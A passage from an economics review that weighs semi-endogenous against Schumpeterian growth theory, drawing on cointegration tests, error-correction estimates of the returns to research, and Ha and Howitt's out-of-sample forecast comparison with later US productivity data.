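Suppose average productivity growth is 1.4 percent a year, λ is one and r is one third, and research input rises evenly over five years to 10 percent above its previous path. Productivity will eventually be about 3.2 percent higher, but only about 0.3 percent higher after the five years. A regression on five-year changes would put q at about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the true long-run effect. Estimates that small are easy to overlook or dismiss. Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues obtain 0.03 for domestic research spending when they allow each industry in each country its own average growth rate, and Ang and Madsen obtain 0.08.

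p cannot distinguish the theories either, because it can be positive under both. Adding last year's gap to the regression would turn it into an error-correction model and make the comparison fairer. Herzer concedes that Madsen and his co-authors had a reason to leave the gap out, since they found little evidence of cointegration between productivity and research. But if their cointegration tests missed a slow adjustment, the growth regressions wrongly omit the gap as a result, so they are not independent evidence.

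Another, older problem is unbalanced regressions. Minniti and Venturini (2017) found that American manufacturing industries with a higher share of research workers had faster growth in output per worker. Their tests strongly indicated that this share had a unit root, but the results for growth were mixed. If growth is stationary, the estimated effect is spurious.

### Countries and industries that move together

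Pooling countries or industries gives the tests many more observations, which should help them detect slow adjustment. But the series share shocks, so the extra observations add less information than independent ones would. An oil crisis or a world recession, for example, lowers measured productivity in most countries at once. Tests that treat the series as independent can reject a unit root, or the absence of cointegration, too often.

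Ang and Madsen's panel unit-root tests are of an older type that assumes countries' data are independent of each other. This assumption is even less plausible because Ang and Madsen constructed the missing early figures for Korea and Singapore from those of other countries in the panel.

Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues checked for this problem and rejected independence for every variable. They then used Hashem Pesaran's unit-root test, which adds the panel average to each series' regression so that shared shocks do not count as separate evidence. With this test, all their measures of research intensity had a unit root, contrary to Schumpeterian theory.

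Their cointegration tests show how much the choice of method can matter. For TFP, research spending and employment together, all seven of Pedroni's statistics indicated cointegration, with p-values that round to zero. Joakim Westerlund's four tests gave no sign of it, with p-values from 0.58 to 0.99 after allowing for shared shocks. Shared shocks may explain part of the difference, but the two sets of tests also differ in other ways.

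Panel results can also mislead by combining industries that work differently. Fedderke and Liu found that their panel of South African manufacturing industries seemed to support Schumpeterian theory. When they tested each industry separately, that support came mainly from chemicals, machinery and transport equipment, and basic iron and steel. They consider separate time series more reliable for this reason, although each series covers only 21 years for South Africa and 23 for the OECD industries.

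Herzer doubts that their results support either theory, because many of the coefficients lie outside the range any of the models allows. He also objects that they tested for cointegration among four series: new ideas, existing knowledge, research input and the size of the industry. Semi-endogenous theory requires cointegration among the last three alone. If the four series have only one cointegrating relation and it includes new ideas, the other three are not cointegrated.

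### Herzer's tests with researcher counts

Herzer designed his own tests to avoid these problems. He measured ideas by TFP and research input by the number of full-time-equivalent researchers. His American data start in 1981, the first year with complete figures, and give 34 annual observations. He also assembled 500 observations on 19 other OECD countries, each with at least 20 years of data. To allow for shared shocks, he subtracted each year's cross-country average from the data before running Pedroni's tests. He also ran a panel test that includes such averages in the regressions.

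| Test | Value that indicates cointegration at 5% | Researchers and employment | TFP and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engle-Granger p-value, United States | Below 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Bounds test, United States | Above 5.73 | 1.21 | 10.51 |
| Four Pedroni statistics, 19 countries | Below −1.64 | −0.20 to 0.58 | −3.67 to −2.40 |
| Panel error-correction test, 19 countries | Below −2.65 | −1.95 | −2.94 |

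This is the opposite of what Ha and Howitt found. The number of researchers appears to follow productivity but not employment, which fits semi-endogenous theory but not the Schumpeterian or hybrid model. The estimated r is 0.37 for the United States and about 0.16 for the other countries.

Herzer also ran a type of test that Ha and Howitt did not report, whose null hypothesis is that productivity and researchers are cointegrated. The test did not reject cointegration in the American data, with p-values of 0.69 and 0.39 for two estimation methods. This supports his conclusion only mildly, because with little more than 30 observations the test would often fail to reject cointegration even if the series were unrelated.

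The trends in the American data raise a more serious doubt. If log TFP and the log number of researchers both fluctuated around straight lines between 1981 and 2014, multiplying one series by the ratio of the two slopes and subtracting it from the other would give a stationary series, even if the two were unrelated. Herzer's unit-root tests do not include a trend, so they cannot rule this out. If the series did behave this way, his r of 0.37 would be just the naive ratio of growth rates. A sample in which research growth changed sharply would provide a better test, but the largest changes came before 1981, when the researcher counts have gaps.

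Herzer's US estimates also imply surprisingly fast adjustment, with about a third of the gap closing each year, compared with about 4 percent in the semi-endogenous model with φ = −2. This speed explains how he could detect cointegration with so few years of data, but it may partly reflect booms and recessions that affect both productivity and research hiring.

His panel results have a different limitation. Subtracting the average across countries removes shared shocks, but it also removes any growth in knowledge that all countries share. The panel therefore tests whether countries whose research grows faster than average also have faster productivity growth than average. If ideas cross borders easily, a country's own research should affect its relative productivity less than world research affects world productivity. This may be why r is so much lower in the panel than in the United States.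 Ziesemer (2021), in *Semi-endogenous growth models with domestic and foreign private and public R&D linked*, treats domestic and foreign research as separate inputs, so the shared growth doesn't have to be removed.

### Researchers or research spending

When Herzer replaced the number of researchers with research spending, adjusted for inflation with the GDP price index, he found no support for either theory. He mentions this in his conclusion without giving the figures.

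His explanation is that the GDP price index is the wrong one for deflating research spending. Suppose research spending rises by 6 percent in a year when general prices rise by 2 percent, but researchers' pay and equipment prices rise by 4 percent. Deflated spending grows by about 4 percent, although the amount of research has grown by only about 2 percent. A constant error would only change the estimated r. But if the price of research relative to other goods wanders over time, it adds a wandering component to measured research input, and a cointegration test may then miss a true relation between research and productivity.

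This would weaken the spending-based evidence against semi-endogenous theory in particular. Tests of Schumpeterian theory can avoid the problem by using research spending as a share of GDP, because the same price index applies to both and cancels out. This fix isn't available for tests that compare productivity with research spending itself.

But this explanation does not show that the number of researchers is the right measure. A headcount treats every researcher as equally productive and leaves out laboratories, instruments and computers. If these have become more important, researcher counts understate the growth of research input. We would also expect Herzer's result with spending if neither theory were true.

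The choice of measure also affects the Schumpeterian results. In India, the researcher share was the only measure to fail the stationarity test, and the Asian statistics are weaker for research workers than for spending. In Ha and Howitt's civilian data, the spending measures passed but the researcher shares failed. The industry studies are an exception, since Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues and Fedderke and Liu measured research intensity by spending and still found a unit root.

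## Estimating the returns to research from an error-correction model

If log productivity and log research input are cointegrated, the slope of the long-run line between them is r, the returns to research. Estimates of r for the United States range from about 0.08 to 0.37, depending on the method, the period and the units of productivity.

Estimates of φ, which describes how quickly research gets harder, vary far more. Herzer reports 0.656 for the United States, while Ha and Howitt obtain values as low as −5.2. One reason is that Herzer interprets the speed of adjustment as 1−φ. Under the idea production function, it is g(1−φ), where g is average productivity growth. At 1 percent growth, the two expressions differ by a factor of 100.

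### Why the slope equals r

The slope from the first step of the Engle-Granger method estimates r because any other slope would leave a drifting gap between log productivity and the fitted line. Suppose r is 0.35 and research input grows by 4 percent a year for fifty years, which raises ln X by 2. With a slope of 0.45, the gap would drift down by 0.2, or nearly 20 percent of productivity. We can estimate r without knowing how quickly productivity responds to research, because r is the total response once adjustment is complete.

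### Why reverse causality does little harm in long samples

In an ordinary regression, the explanatory variable must be unrelated to the error. Research input fails this condition because firms hire more researchers in booms, when measured productivity also rises.

The resulting bias in the slope is the covariance between ln X and the gap, divided by the variance of ln X. As the sample gets longer, the covariance stays about the same because the gap is stationary. The variance of ln X rises because research input keeps moving away from its starting level, so the bias shrinks towards zero.

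Suppose research input grows at 4 percent a year and business cycles typically move it 2 percent above or below its path. The same cycles move productivity 2 percent above or below its long-run relation to research, in perfect step. A regression in levels then overestimates the slope by about 0.03 with ten years of data and about 0.001 with fifty. Taking yearly changes removes the trend and leaves only the cycles, so a regression on those changes would overestimate the slope by 1.0, however long the sample.

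Jones uses this argument to defend ordinary least squares on data for 1950–1993. He adds that temporary measurement errors and mistakes about the lag between research and productivity matter little for the same reason. He estimates r = 0.323 by regressing log research input on log productivity, and 0.313 from the reverse regression.

The argument works less well when the gap closes slowly. Suppose productivity starts 5 percent above its long-run relation to research and ends 5 percent below it fifty years later. If the gap falls steadily while ln X rises by 2, the estimated slope will be 0.05 too low. Several centuries of data would average out such drifts, but fifty years may contain only one. Jones's standard errors of 0.014 and 0.019 allow for some persistence in the gap, but such corrections usually understate the uncertainty when a gap lasts for much of the sample.

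### Dynamic and fully modified least squares

Two refinements remove the bias that comes from short-run links between research and productivity. James Stock and Mark Watson published dynamic ordinary least squares (DOLS) in 1993. It adds past, current and future changes in research input to the regression. With one year on each side, the equation is

ln A = constant + r × ln X + d₁ × last year's change in ln X + d₂ × this year's change + d₃ × next year's change + remaining gap

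A boom that raises both productivity and hiring produces an unusual change in ln X, and the extra terms absorb its effect. The equation also includes next year's change because higher productivity may lead firms to hire more researchers later. If the equation includes enough of these changes, the remaining gap is unrelated to research input at any date, and the t-statistic on r is valid in long samples.

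Fully modified ordinary least squares (FMOLS), which Peter Phillips and Bruce Hansen published in 1990, adds no terms to the regression. It first runs the simple regression and uses the residuals to estimate how closely the gap and the changes in research input move together over time. It then subtracts from ln A the part of the gap that those changes predict, corrects for the lingering effect of past shocks, and re-estimates the slope.

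For the United States, Herzer estimates r at 0.374 with DOLS and 0.380 with FMOLS, with standard errors of about 0.01. For 19 other countries, the panel versions of DOLS and FMOLS give 0.168 and 0.155. He relies on the DOLS estimates because DOLS performs better in small samples, although the changes it adds to the regression reduce his US sample from 34 observations to 31.

Neither method corrects for a slow drift in the gap that coincides with the trend in research. Both assume that the series are cointegrated.

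### The slope as a ratio of growth rates

Suppose productivity grows at exactly 1.4 percent a year and research input at 4 percent. Each year adds 0.014 to ln A and 0.04 to ln X, so a plot of ln A against ln X is a straight line with a slope of 0.35, the naive ratio of growth rates. Any other series that grew by 4 percent a year would give the same slope if it replaced research input.

The American estimates are close to this case. In Jones's data, productivity grew by 1.46 percent a year and research input in the five largest advanced economies by 4.83 percent, a ratio of 0.30. He describes his regressions as formalising that calculation. Ha and Howitt's slope of 0.263 is also near the ratio of 0.30 in their data. Research input grew fastest in the early years of their sample, which makes the relation between the two series curved and lowers the fitted slope.

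So the standard errors are small mainly because both trends were smooth. Evidence that research drives productivity has to come from periods when research input or productivity departs from its trend.

Jones uses some of that information by estimating the error-correction model directly:

growth of A = constant + gλ × [ln X − (1/r) × ln A] + shock

He sets λ in advance and estimates r.

| Assumed λ | Estimated r | Standard error |
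|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.123 | 0.044 |
| 0.25 | 0.076 | 0.033 |

These estimates are far below the 0.32 from the regression on levels, although both use the same data. Productivity growth slowed between 1950 and 1993, so the expression in brackets must have fallen. Because research input was rising, the expression could fall only if 1/r was large, and therefore r small. A smaller λ requires a larger fall to explain the same slowdown, and so an even smaller r. Jones concludes that uncertainty about the right equation matters more than the sampling error of any one estimate.

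Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio of growth rates is a good approximation if research input rises throughout the period and λ is large. If λ is small for a given r, productivity adjusts slowly, so its recent growth partly reflects how far it was from its long-run level when the data began. On US data for 1948–2014, the ratio gives about 0.27. Their preferred model, which includes random shocks and makes no linear approximation, gives 0.25.

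### Converting estimates to the same units

The value of r also depends on whether a study measures A as plain TFP or as labour-augmenting productivity, which treats progress as if it multiplied the number of workers. In the labour-augmenting case, with a capital share of α, output is

Y = K^α × (A × h × L)^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is the number of workers and h is their average skill. Plain TFP multiplies the whole production function instead, so it equals A^(1−α). Its logarithm is (1−α) × ln A, and therefore

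r for plain TFP = (1−α) × r for labour-augmenting productivity

Jones uses labour-augmenting productivity with a capital share of one third, and Ha and Howitt use it with a share of 0.3. Herzer uses plain TFP. The last column of the table converts the other two sets of estimates to plain TFP.

| Study and research input | Method | Published r | r for plain TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, five economies | Least squares on levels | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.22 |
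| Jones, five economies | Error-correction model, λ between 0.25 and 1 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Ha and Howitt, five economies | Least squares on levels | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Herzer, United States | DOLS | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Herzer, 19 other countries | Panel DOLS | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Herzer's American estimate is about 1.4 times Ha and Howitt's before conversion and twice theirs after it. He counts only American researchers and covers a later period, and a research series that grows more slowly gives a larger slope.

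The units also affect φ. Switching from labour-augmenting productivity to plain TFP leaves λ unchanged but divides 1−φ by 1−α. With a capital share of one third, φ = 0.2 in labour-augmenting units becomes φ = −0.2 for plain TFP. The choice of units can therefore change the sign of φ, but not whether it is below one.

### Using the speed of adjustment to separate λ and φ

The slope gives only the ratio λ/(1−φ). To separate the two parameters, one can use the speed at which productivity returns to its long-run relation after a shock. The linear approximation behind the cointegration tests gives this speed as g(1−φ):

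growth of A = constant − g(1−φ) × [ln A − r × ln X]

The coefficient includes g because the production function determines the logarithm of the growth rate. When productivity is 1 percent above its long-run relation to research, growth falls by 1−φ percent of its own value, not by 1−φ percentage points. Jones obtains the same coefficient when he linearises his version of the model. The coefficient sets the speed at which a gap closes, which should not depend on the units of A. It doesn't, because switching to plain TFP multiplies g by 1−α and divides 1−φ by the same number.

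With r = 0.35 and productivity growth of 1 percent, different values of λ imply very different speeds:

| λ | φ | Share of the gap that closes each year | Half-life of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.86 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| 0.5 | −0.43 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.3% | 243 years |

In principle, then, an estimate of the speed separates λ from φ.

The theory also sets an upper limit on the speed. Since 1−φ equals λ/r, the speed is λ × g/r, and g/r is the growth rate of research input when growth is steady. λ cannot exceed one in the standard model, so if research input grows by 4 percent a year, no more than about 4 percent of a small gap can close each year.

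The approximation is less accurate when growth is far from its long-run rate. Jones considers an economy where research input grows by 1 percent a year, λ is one and r is 0.33. When growth is near its long-run rate, half of the remaining gap would take 69 years to close. When growth starts at 1.46 percent, more than four times the long-run rate, halving the gap takes only about 21 years, because adjustment is faster when growth is faster. When interpreting an estimate, g should therefore be average growth in the sample, not the theoretical long-run rate.

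### Herzer's values of λ and φ

Herzer estimates the speed from a regression of productivity growth on last year's gap and recent changes in the series. He subtracts the estimated speed from one to obtain φ. To obtain λ, he repeats the regression with the gap measured in units of research, as ln X − (1/r) × ln A.

| | Coefficient on the productivity gap | Reported φ | Reported λ | Implied r = λ/(1−φ) |
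|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.344 | 0.656 | 0.129 | 0.375 |
| 19 other countries | −0.070 | 0.930 | 0.012 | 0.17 |

The implied values of r match his DOLS slopes, but this does not confirm them. The second gap is the first divided by −r, so its coefficient must equal r times the speed, whatever the data. For the United States, 0.374 × 0.344 = 0.129. The second regression therefore contains no new information about λ.

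Taken literally, λ = 0.129 means that doubling the number of American researchers raises the rate of discovery by only 9 percent. In the other countries, doubling the number of researchers would raise the rate by less than 1 percent. Herzer infers that researchers duplicate much of one another's work, and more so outside the United States.

His conversion comes from this equation:

ln A = constant + φ × ln A last year + λ × ln X + shock

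Subtracting last year's ln A from both sides gives an adjustment coefficient of 1−φ. But in this equation last year's knowledge and this year's research determine the whole stock of knowledge, whereas in the idea production function they determine only the addition to it, so the two equations use the same symbols for different quantities.

This makes a large difference to predicted growth, as a calculation that is not in Herzer's paper shows. Output per worker grew by 1.6 percent a year in his American data, which corresponds to TFP growth of roughly 1 percent. If TFP is 10 percent below its long-run relation to research, the production function with φ = 0.656 implies that growth rises from 1 percent to 1 × 0.9^(−0.344), or 1.04 percent. With the coefficient Herzer estimates, growth would rise to about 4.6 percent.

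| | United States | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life implied by the estimated speed | 1.6 years | 9.6 years |
| Half-life implied by the reported φ, at 1 percent growth | About 200 years | About 990 years |
| φ after dividing the speed by g = 0.01 | −33 | −6 |
| λ after the same correction | 13 | 1.2 |

The corrected American values are not credible either. A λ of 13 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplied the rate of discovery by about 8,000. The upper limit implies that research input would have to grow by at least 34 percent a year to close 34 percent of the gap each year. The estimated speed must therefore reflect something other than the production of ideas.

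Business cycles and temporary measurement errors are likely causes, because the gaps they create usually close within a few years. If the gap includes both these short-lived movements and a slow one caused by research, a single coefficient mostly captures the fast part. Small-sample bias, which makes a random walk seem to return to its average, exaggerates the speed further. The bias is about 0.1 with 50 observations and roughly inversely proportional to sample length, so with 31 observations it would be about 0.17, half of Herzer's estimate.

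Jones found much the same speed in earlier data. When he estimated λ instead of imposing a value, he got λ = 4.5 and r = 0.27, which together imply that 24 percent of the gap closes each year. He considered this λ implausibly large and attributed it to business cycles that raise research and productivity together. Applying Herzer's conversion to the same regression would have given λ = 0.07 and φ = 0.76, which look like ordinary parameter values.

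The panel result is easier to reconcile with the theory. The corrected λ of 1.2 has a standard error of about 0.2, so it is compatible with λ = 1, which would put φ at around −5 or −6. But the panel compares countries, and a country that falls behind can catch up by adopting foreign technology, which would also close gaps faster than its own research could.

### What this means for other published estimates

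The missing factor of g probably also affects other studies. According to Herzer's review, economists who start from the logarithmic equation generally replace the logarithm of the growth rate on the left side with the growth rate itself, so their coefficients on research estimate gλ. Herzer reports that Madsen's 2008 estimates of λ were mostly below 0.04. With 2 percent productivity growth, a coefficient of 0.02 corresponds to λ = 1, so values that seem to indicate almost total duplication may indicate none. Venturini used the logarithm of the patenting rate, which needs no such correction, and found a λ between zero and one.

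The correction may also remove a contradiction in the evidence for semi-endogenous theory. Kruse-Andersen's American results are consistent with fishing-out, in which the easiest discoveries come first and φ is negative. Herzer's positive φ seems to contradict this, but his estimates give a negative φ once the speed is divided by g. However, the American value is too extreme to count as support.

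Erdil and colleagues mention a meta-analysis by Neves and Sequeira (2018), which found that the returns to a larger stock of ideas diminish only weakly. An average of published values of φ is hard to interpret if some studies calculate φ from the speed of adjustment without dividing by g, and others measure A in different units.

λ and φ are hard to estimate even when the algebra is correct. Erdil and colleagues fit the production function to annual American data and obtain 1−φ = 5.42 and λ = 1.33, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range for φ from about −9.5 to 0.6. The logarithms of research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 annual observations separate the two parameters only about as well as three would if the logarithms were uncorrelated. The estimate of λ is not significantly different from zero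 (p = 0.13), so the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity. If one assumes that λ is positive, the estimate of r is much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

Ha and Howitt's fits of the semi-endogenous model show the same problem. The best fit was φ = −5.2 with λ = 1 when the simulated path had to match average productivity growth. Requiring it to match actual productivity in 1953 and 2000 instead moved φ to its upper limit of one and λ to 0.07, but the typical error hardly changed.

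### Estimates from measures of knowledge

Some studies measure knowledge separately from TFP. Abdih and Joutz (2006), in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*, find two cointegrating relations. One is a long-run knowledge production function, and the other is a positive relation between TFP and the stock of knowledge. They conclude that existing knowledge strongly helps create new knowledge.

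A study that counts new ideas directly can use the log of that count as the dependent variable. The coefficient on the log of the knowledge stock is then φ, with no factor of g. But this φ describes the chosen measure of knowledge, so comparing it with estimates from TFP requires a conversion like the one for units.

Suppose φ for the stock of knowledge is 0.8, and a 1 percent larger stock raises TFP by 0.1 percent. For TFP, 1−φ is then 0.2/0.1 = 2, so φ is −1. With λ = 0.4, a 1 percent rise in research eventually raises the knowledge stock by 2 percent but TFP by only 0.2 percent. Strong spillovers in producing knowledge are therefore compatible with steeply diminishing returns for productivity. Results like Abdih and Joutz's contradict a negative φ for TFP only if knowledge raises TFP strongly enough.

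Bottazzi and Peri (2007), in *The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation in the Long Run*, relate research employment to patent applications across OECD countries. They find that a country's knowledge, its research resources and the stock of foreign knowledge move together in the long run, and that foreign knowledge has a large effect on domestic innovation. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's database of replications, Bottasso and colleagues confirmed the main results in 2014 with a method that allows for shared shocks, and found an even larger role for knowledge spillovers.

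If an estimate of r uses only domestic researchers, and research grows at home and abroad at the same time, the slope on domestic research also captures the effect of foreign research. The estimate then overstates what a country would gain by expanding its research alone. Herzer also notes that Bottazzi and Peri leave out the size of the economy, so their results cannot distinguish the semi-endogenous model from the hybrid.

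They also estimate that an increase in American research has its largest effect on innovation after five to ten years. This is compatible with productivity adjusting over decades, because patent applications measure the flow of new ideas. The stock of knowledge keeps rising relative to its old path for as long as that flow stays above normal, so productivity can keep adjusting long after patenting has peaked.

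## Comparing the models by out-of-sample forecasts

Another way to compare the theories is to fit each model to the data up to a cut-off year and see which one better predicts productivity afterwards. Ha and Howitt did this with American data ending in 2000. The Schumpeterian model's average error was about half that of the semi-endogenous model, which kept forecasting a slowdown that had not happened by then. Productivity growth did fall sharply a few years after their data ended.

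### How the contest works

Ha and Howitt turn the idea production function into a rule for moving from one year to the next:

- Semi-endogenous: A next year = A + δ × X^λ × A^φ
- Schumpeterian: A next year = A × (1 + δ × (X/Q)^λ)

X is the number of researchers in the five largest advanced economies, and X/Q is American research spending as a share of GDP. The contest then has four steps:

1. Pick a starting level of productivity for 1953 and values for the parameters, with λ between zero and one.
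2. Run the rule forward, using the actual research figures for each year but the model's own productivity from the year before.
3. Adjust the starting level and the parameters until the simulated path is as close as possible to actual log productivity up to the cut-off year.
4. Continue the simulation to 2000 with the same parameters and the actual later research figures, and measure the errors.

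The error measure is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. An error of 5 means the simulated path is typically about 5 percent from actual productivity.

### How little the fit says about φ

Before forecasting anything, Ha and Howitt fitted the models to the whole period from 1953 to 2000.

| Model | φ | λ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous | −4.9 | 1 | 4.35 |
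| Schumpeterian | 1 (fixed) | 1 | 4.49 |
| Semi-endogenous, with r fixed at 0.263 | −2.8 | 1 | 4.63 |
| Straight trend, without research | – | – | 4.67 |

The semi-endogenous model fits best, but it has one more free parameter than the Schumpeterian model. When Ha and Howitt remove that advantage by fixing r, it does slightly worse than the Schumpeterian model. No model does much better than a straight line. Deviations from a simulated path last for years, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

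The semi-endogenous model fits poorly because American productivity growth followed a U shape, falling between the mid-1960s and 1975 and then rising until 2000. When the growth of research input is slowing, the model can produce growth that falls, or that rises and then falls, but never a U. The closest it can come is a flat line, which requires φ = 1, a value the theory rules out. Ha and Howitt ran six versions of the semi-endogenous fit, some of which forced the path to match average growth or the first and last years, and three of the six ended at φ = 1.

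Parameters that fit the past about equally well can imply very different future growth rates. Suppose research input grows by 3 percent a year. With φ = −4.9 and λ = 1, productivity growth eventually falls to 3/5.9, or about 0.5 percent a year. With φ = 1 and λ close to zero, it stays near 1.4 percent indefinitely.

### The forecasts

Ha and Howitt used four cut-off years and fitted each model in three ways, which gives twelve comparisons. The last two columns show the version that sets simulated productivity equal to actual productivity in the cut-off year, so that the forecast starts from the right level.

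| Cut-off | Semi-endogenous, average of three fits | Schumpeterian, average of three fits | Semi-endogenous, from the right level | Schumpeterian, from the right level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8.11 | 5.90 | 10.90 | 4.37 |
| 1985 | 8.30 | 3.30 | 7.98 | 3.60 |
| 1990 | 8.05 | 3.52 | 6.42 | 3.82 |
| 1995 | 9.57 | 4.68 | 6.83 | 5.46 |
| Average | 8.51 | 4.35 | 8.03 | 4.31 |

The Schumpeterian model forecasts more accurately in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception is one with a 1980 cut-off, where its error is 9.19 against 5.54 for the semi-endogenous model. Even so, by 2000 the Schumpeterian forecast had almost returned to the actual path, while the semi-endogenous forecast was falling further behind it. Leaving out defence and space research does not help the semi-endogenous model, whose average error is then just over twice that of the Schumpeterian model.

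The slowing growth of the research workforce explains the semi-endogenous forecasts. On a straight-line trend, the number of researchers in the five economies was growing by about 8 percent a year in the early 1950s and by little more than 1 percent in 2000. With φ = −4.9 and λ = 1, research input has to grow by 8.3 percent a year (5.9 × 1.4) to keep productivity growth at 1.4 percent. If research input grows by only 3 percent, productivity growth shrinks by about 5 percent of its own value each year. These parameters come from the fit to the whole period, but the forecasts from every cut-off showed growth falling.

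The Schumpeterian model predicted roughly constant growth because the ratio of research spending to GDP changed little. With λ = 1, the ratio's range of 2.1 to 2.9 percent corresponds to productivity growth of about 1.2 to 1.7 percent.

The twelve comparisons provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because they all include the boom of 1996–2000, which neither model predicted and which favours whichever model gives the higher forecast. If the errors from the 1995 cut-off grew by the same amount each year, the two forecasts in the last columns were too low by about 2.1 and 1.6 percentage points a year.

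Research intensity also probably contributed little to the Schumpeterian model's success. The four errors in the table's last column are identical when Ha and Howitt use civilian research spending instead of total spending, although the two ratios have different trends. The most likely explanation is that the fitting procedure set λ to zero, its lower limit. Research then has no effect, and the model is a straight trend. Ha and Howitt do not report forecast errors for a straight trend, so their comparison cannot show that using research intensity gives better forecasts than the trend alone.

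### What the comparison can show when inputs are given

Ha and Howitt give both models the actual number of researchers in later years such as 1995, which nobody knew in 1980. This makes sense for testing the link between research and productivity, since a growth model should not be judged on whether it predicts influences on research input such as defence budgets. The comparison also guards against overfitting, because an extra parameter that improves the fit to past data does not automatically improve the forecasts. But it does not show which theory would have helped a forecaster at the time, who would have had to predict research input as well.

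The later research figures may also contain information about the productivity being forecast, since the boom may have partly caused the high research spending of the late 1990s. A model that uses this spending to predict productivity would then appear more accurate than it should, because part of the relation runs from productivity to research.

The forecast comparison can only distinguish between the growth patterns that the models predict, which for 1980 to 2000 were falling growth and roughly flat growth. Any theory that predicted flat growth would have scored about as well as the Schumpeterian model, whatever its explanation. A period of falling growth would reverse the ranking without proving that research had become harder.

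### What happened after 2000

Two official series cover the years since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) covers private business outside farming. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's series, developed by the economist John Fernald, also corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) gives the averages for the San Francisco series. The last column divides the official figures by 0.7 to convert them to Ha and Howitt's labour-augmenting units.

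| Series | Period | Plain TFP growth, % a year | In Ha and Howitt's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Howitt's data, whole economy | 1950–2000 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Private nonfarm business | 1990–2000 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| | 2000–2007 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| | 2007–2019 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| | 2019–2025 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Business, corrected for intensity of use | 1996–2004 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| | 2005–2022 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | 2023 to mid-2026 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

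Growth did slow in both series. In the San Francisco series, it fell by three quarters in the mid-2000s and then stayed low for 18 years. The average of 0.7 percent is close to the 0.5 percent that the semi-endogenous fit implies in the long run if research input grows by 3 percent a year. In the Bureau's series, growth halved after 2007. But it averaged 0.9 percent over the whole period from 2000 to 2025, the same as in the 1990s, so a forecast that extended the 1990s trend would have been about right by 2025.

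The timing does not fit semi-endogenous theory well. The model forecast a gradual decline in growth from 1980, but growth rose for two decades and then dropped within a few years. Other causes could explain such a sudden drop. Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, confirm that slower TFP growth was the immediate cause of the slowdown in labour productivity, even after allowing for measurement problems. They compare two main explanations, the global financial crisis and a slower trend shared by many countries. Fernald found that the American slowdown began several years before the crisis, which favours the second explanation, but the slower trend could have causes other than slower growth in research.

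The Schumpeterian forecast has fared worse. Research spending averaged 2.43 percent of GDP in Ha and Howitt's data and has recently been about 3.4 percent. With λ = 1, the value in all their Schumpeterian fits to the full period, productivity growth should now be about 2.0 percent a year in their units, but the recent averages are 1.0 and 1.4 percent. Defenders could argue that the higher spending has not had time to raise growth, or that λ is well below one. A λ close to zero would move the forecast closer to the Bureau's figures, but research intensity would then hardly affect growth, and the theory would lose its main policy conclusion.

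Growth may be about to change again. Labour productivity has grown by 2.5 percent a year since early 2023, up from 1.5 percent in 2005–2022, but Li attributes much of its recent strength to investment and more intensive use of workers and machines. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts history into periods of high and low growth. The estimated probability of being in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 was 57 percent using labour productivity and 21 percent using TFP. With data only up to 1997, the same model could not clearly identify the boom then under way. If investment in artificial intelligence brings a boom, a forecast comparison that ends in the middle of it will again favour the more optimistic model.

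### Kruse-Andersen's test and projection

Peter Kruse-Andersen tested the models on a longer American sample and used the results to project future growth. His *R&D-Based Economic Growth, Directed Technical Change, and Environmental Policy* (2017) sets out an early version of this work in full, with data for 1953–2014.

Kruse-Andersen first examines the jump in research spending in the 1950s. A Dickey-Fuller test on the years from 1953 onward rejects a unit root in the ratio of research spending to GDP (−3.95, against a threshold of −3.4), but the same test from 1960 onward does not (−2.26). The test also fails to reject in almost every sample that starts after 1956, including samples that end in 2000, as Ha and Howitt's did. Their evidence that the ratio is stationary therefore depends heavily on a few early years. Kruse-Andersen begins his main analysis in 1960.

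He then looks for a stationary combination of three series:

ln(research spending / GDP) + b × ln(employment) − c × ln A

Employment is included because a larger economy does more research at the same intensity. Schumpeterian theory requires b and c to be zero, while semi-endogenous theory requires both to be positive. If c is positive and b is zero, productivity keeps rising but its growth rate slowly declines towards zero, however fast employment grows.

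| Measure of productivity | c | b | p-value for leaving out productivity | p-value for leaving out employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics TFP | 3.46 | 1.68 | 0.045 | 0.124 |
| Fernald's TFP | 3.44 | 1.64 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| GDP per worker | 2.20 | 1.60 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

All the estimates of b and c are positive and significant, as semi-endogenous theory requires. A c of 3.46 implies r = 1/3.46, or 0.29, which is within the range of earlier American estimates.

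The rejection of Schumpeterian theory is less secure than it appears in the table. When Kruse-Andersen includes the years from 1953 and allows for the 1956 jump, the p-value for leaving out the Bureau's TFP rises from 0.045 to 0.40. He also reports that a simulation method suited to small samples generally gives higher p-values than the ones he relies on. But c stays significantly positive in every 50-year sample he tries, from 1957–2006 to 1965–2014.

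His long-run projection follows from the two coefficients. For the combination to stay stationary at a constant research intensity, TFP must grow b/c, or 0.485, times as fast as employment. If employment keeps growing by 1.55 percent a year, as it did from 1960 to 2014, TFP growth settles at 0.75 percent and growth in GDP per worker at about 1.1 percent. Official labour-force projections imply employment growth of about 0.4 percent, which brings TFP growth below 0.2 percent and growth in GDP per worker below 0.3 percent.

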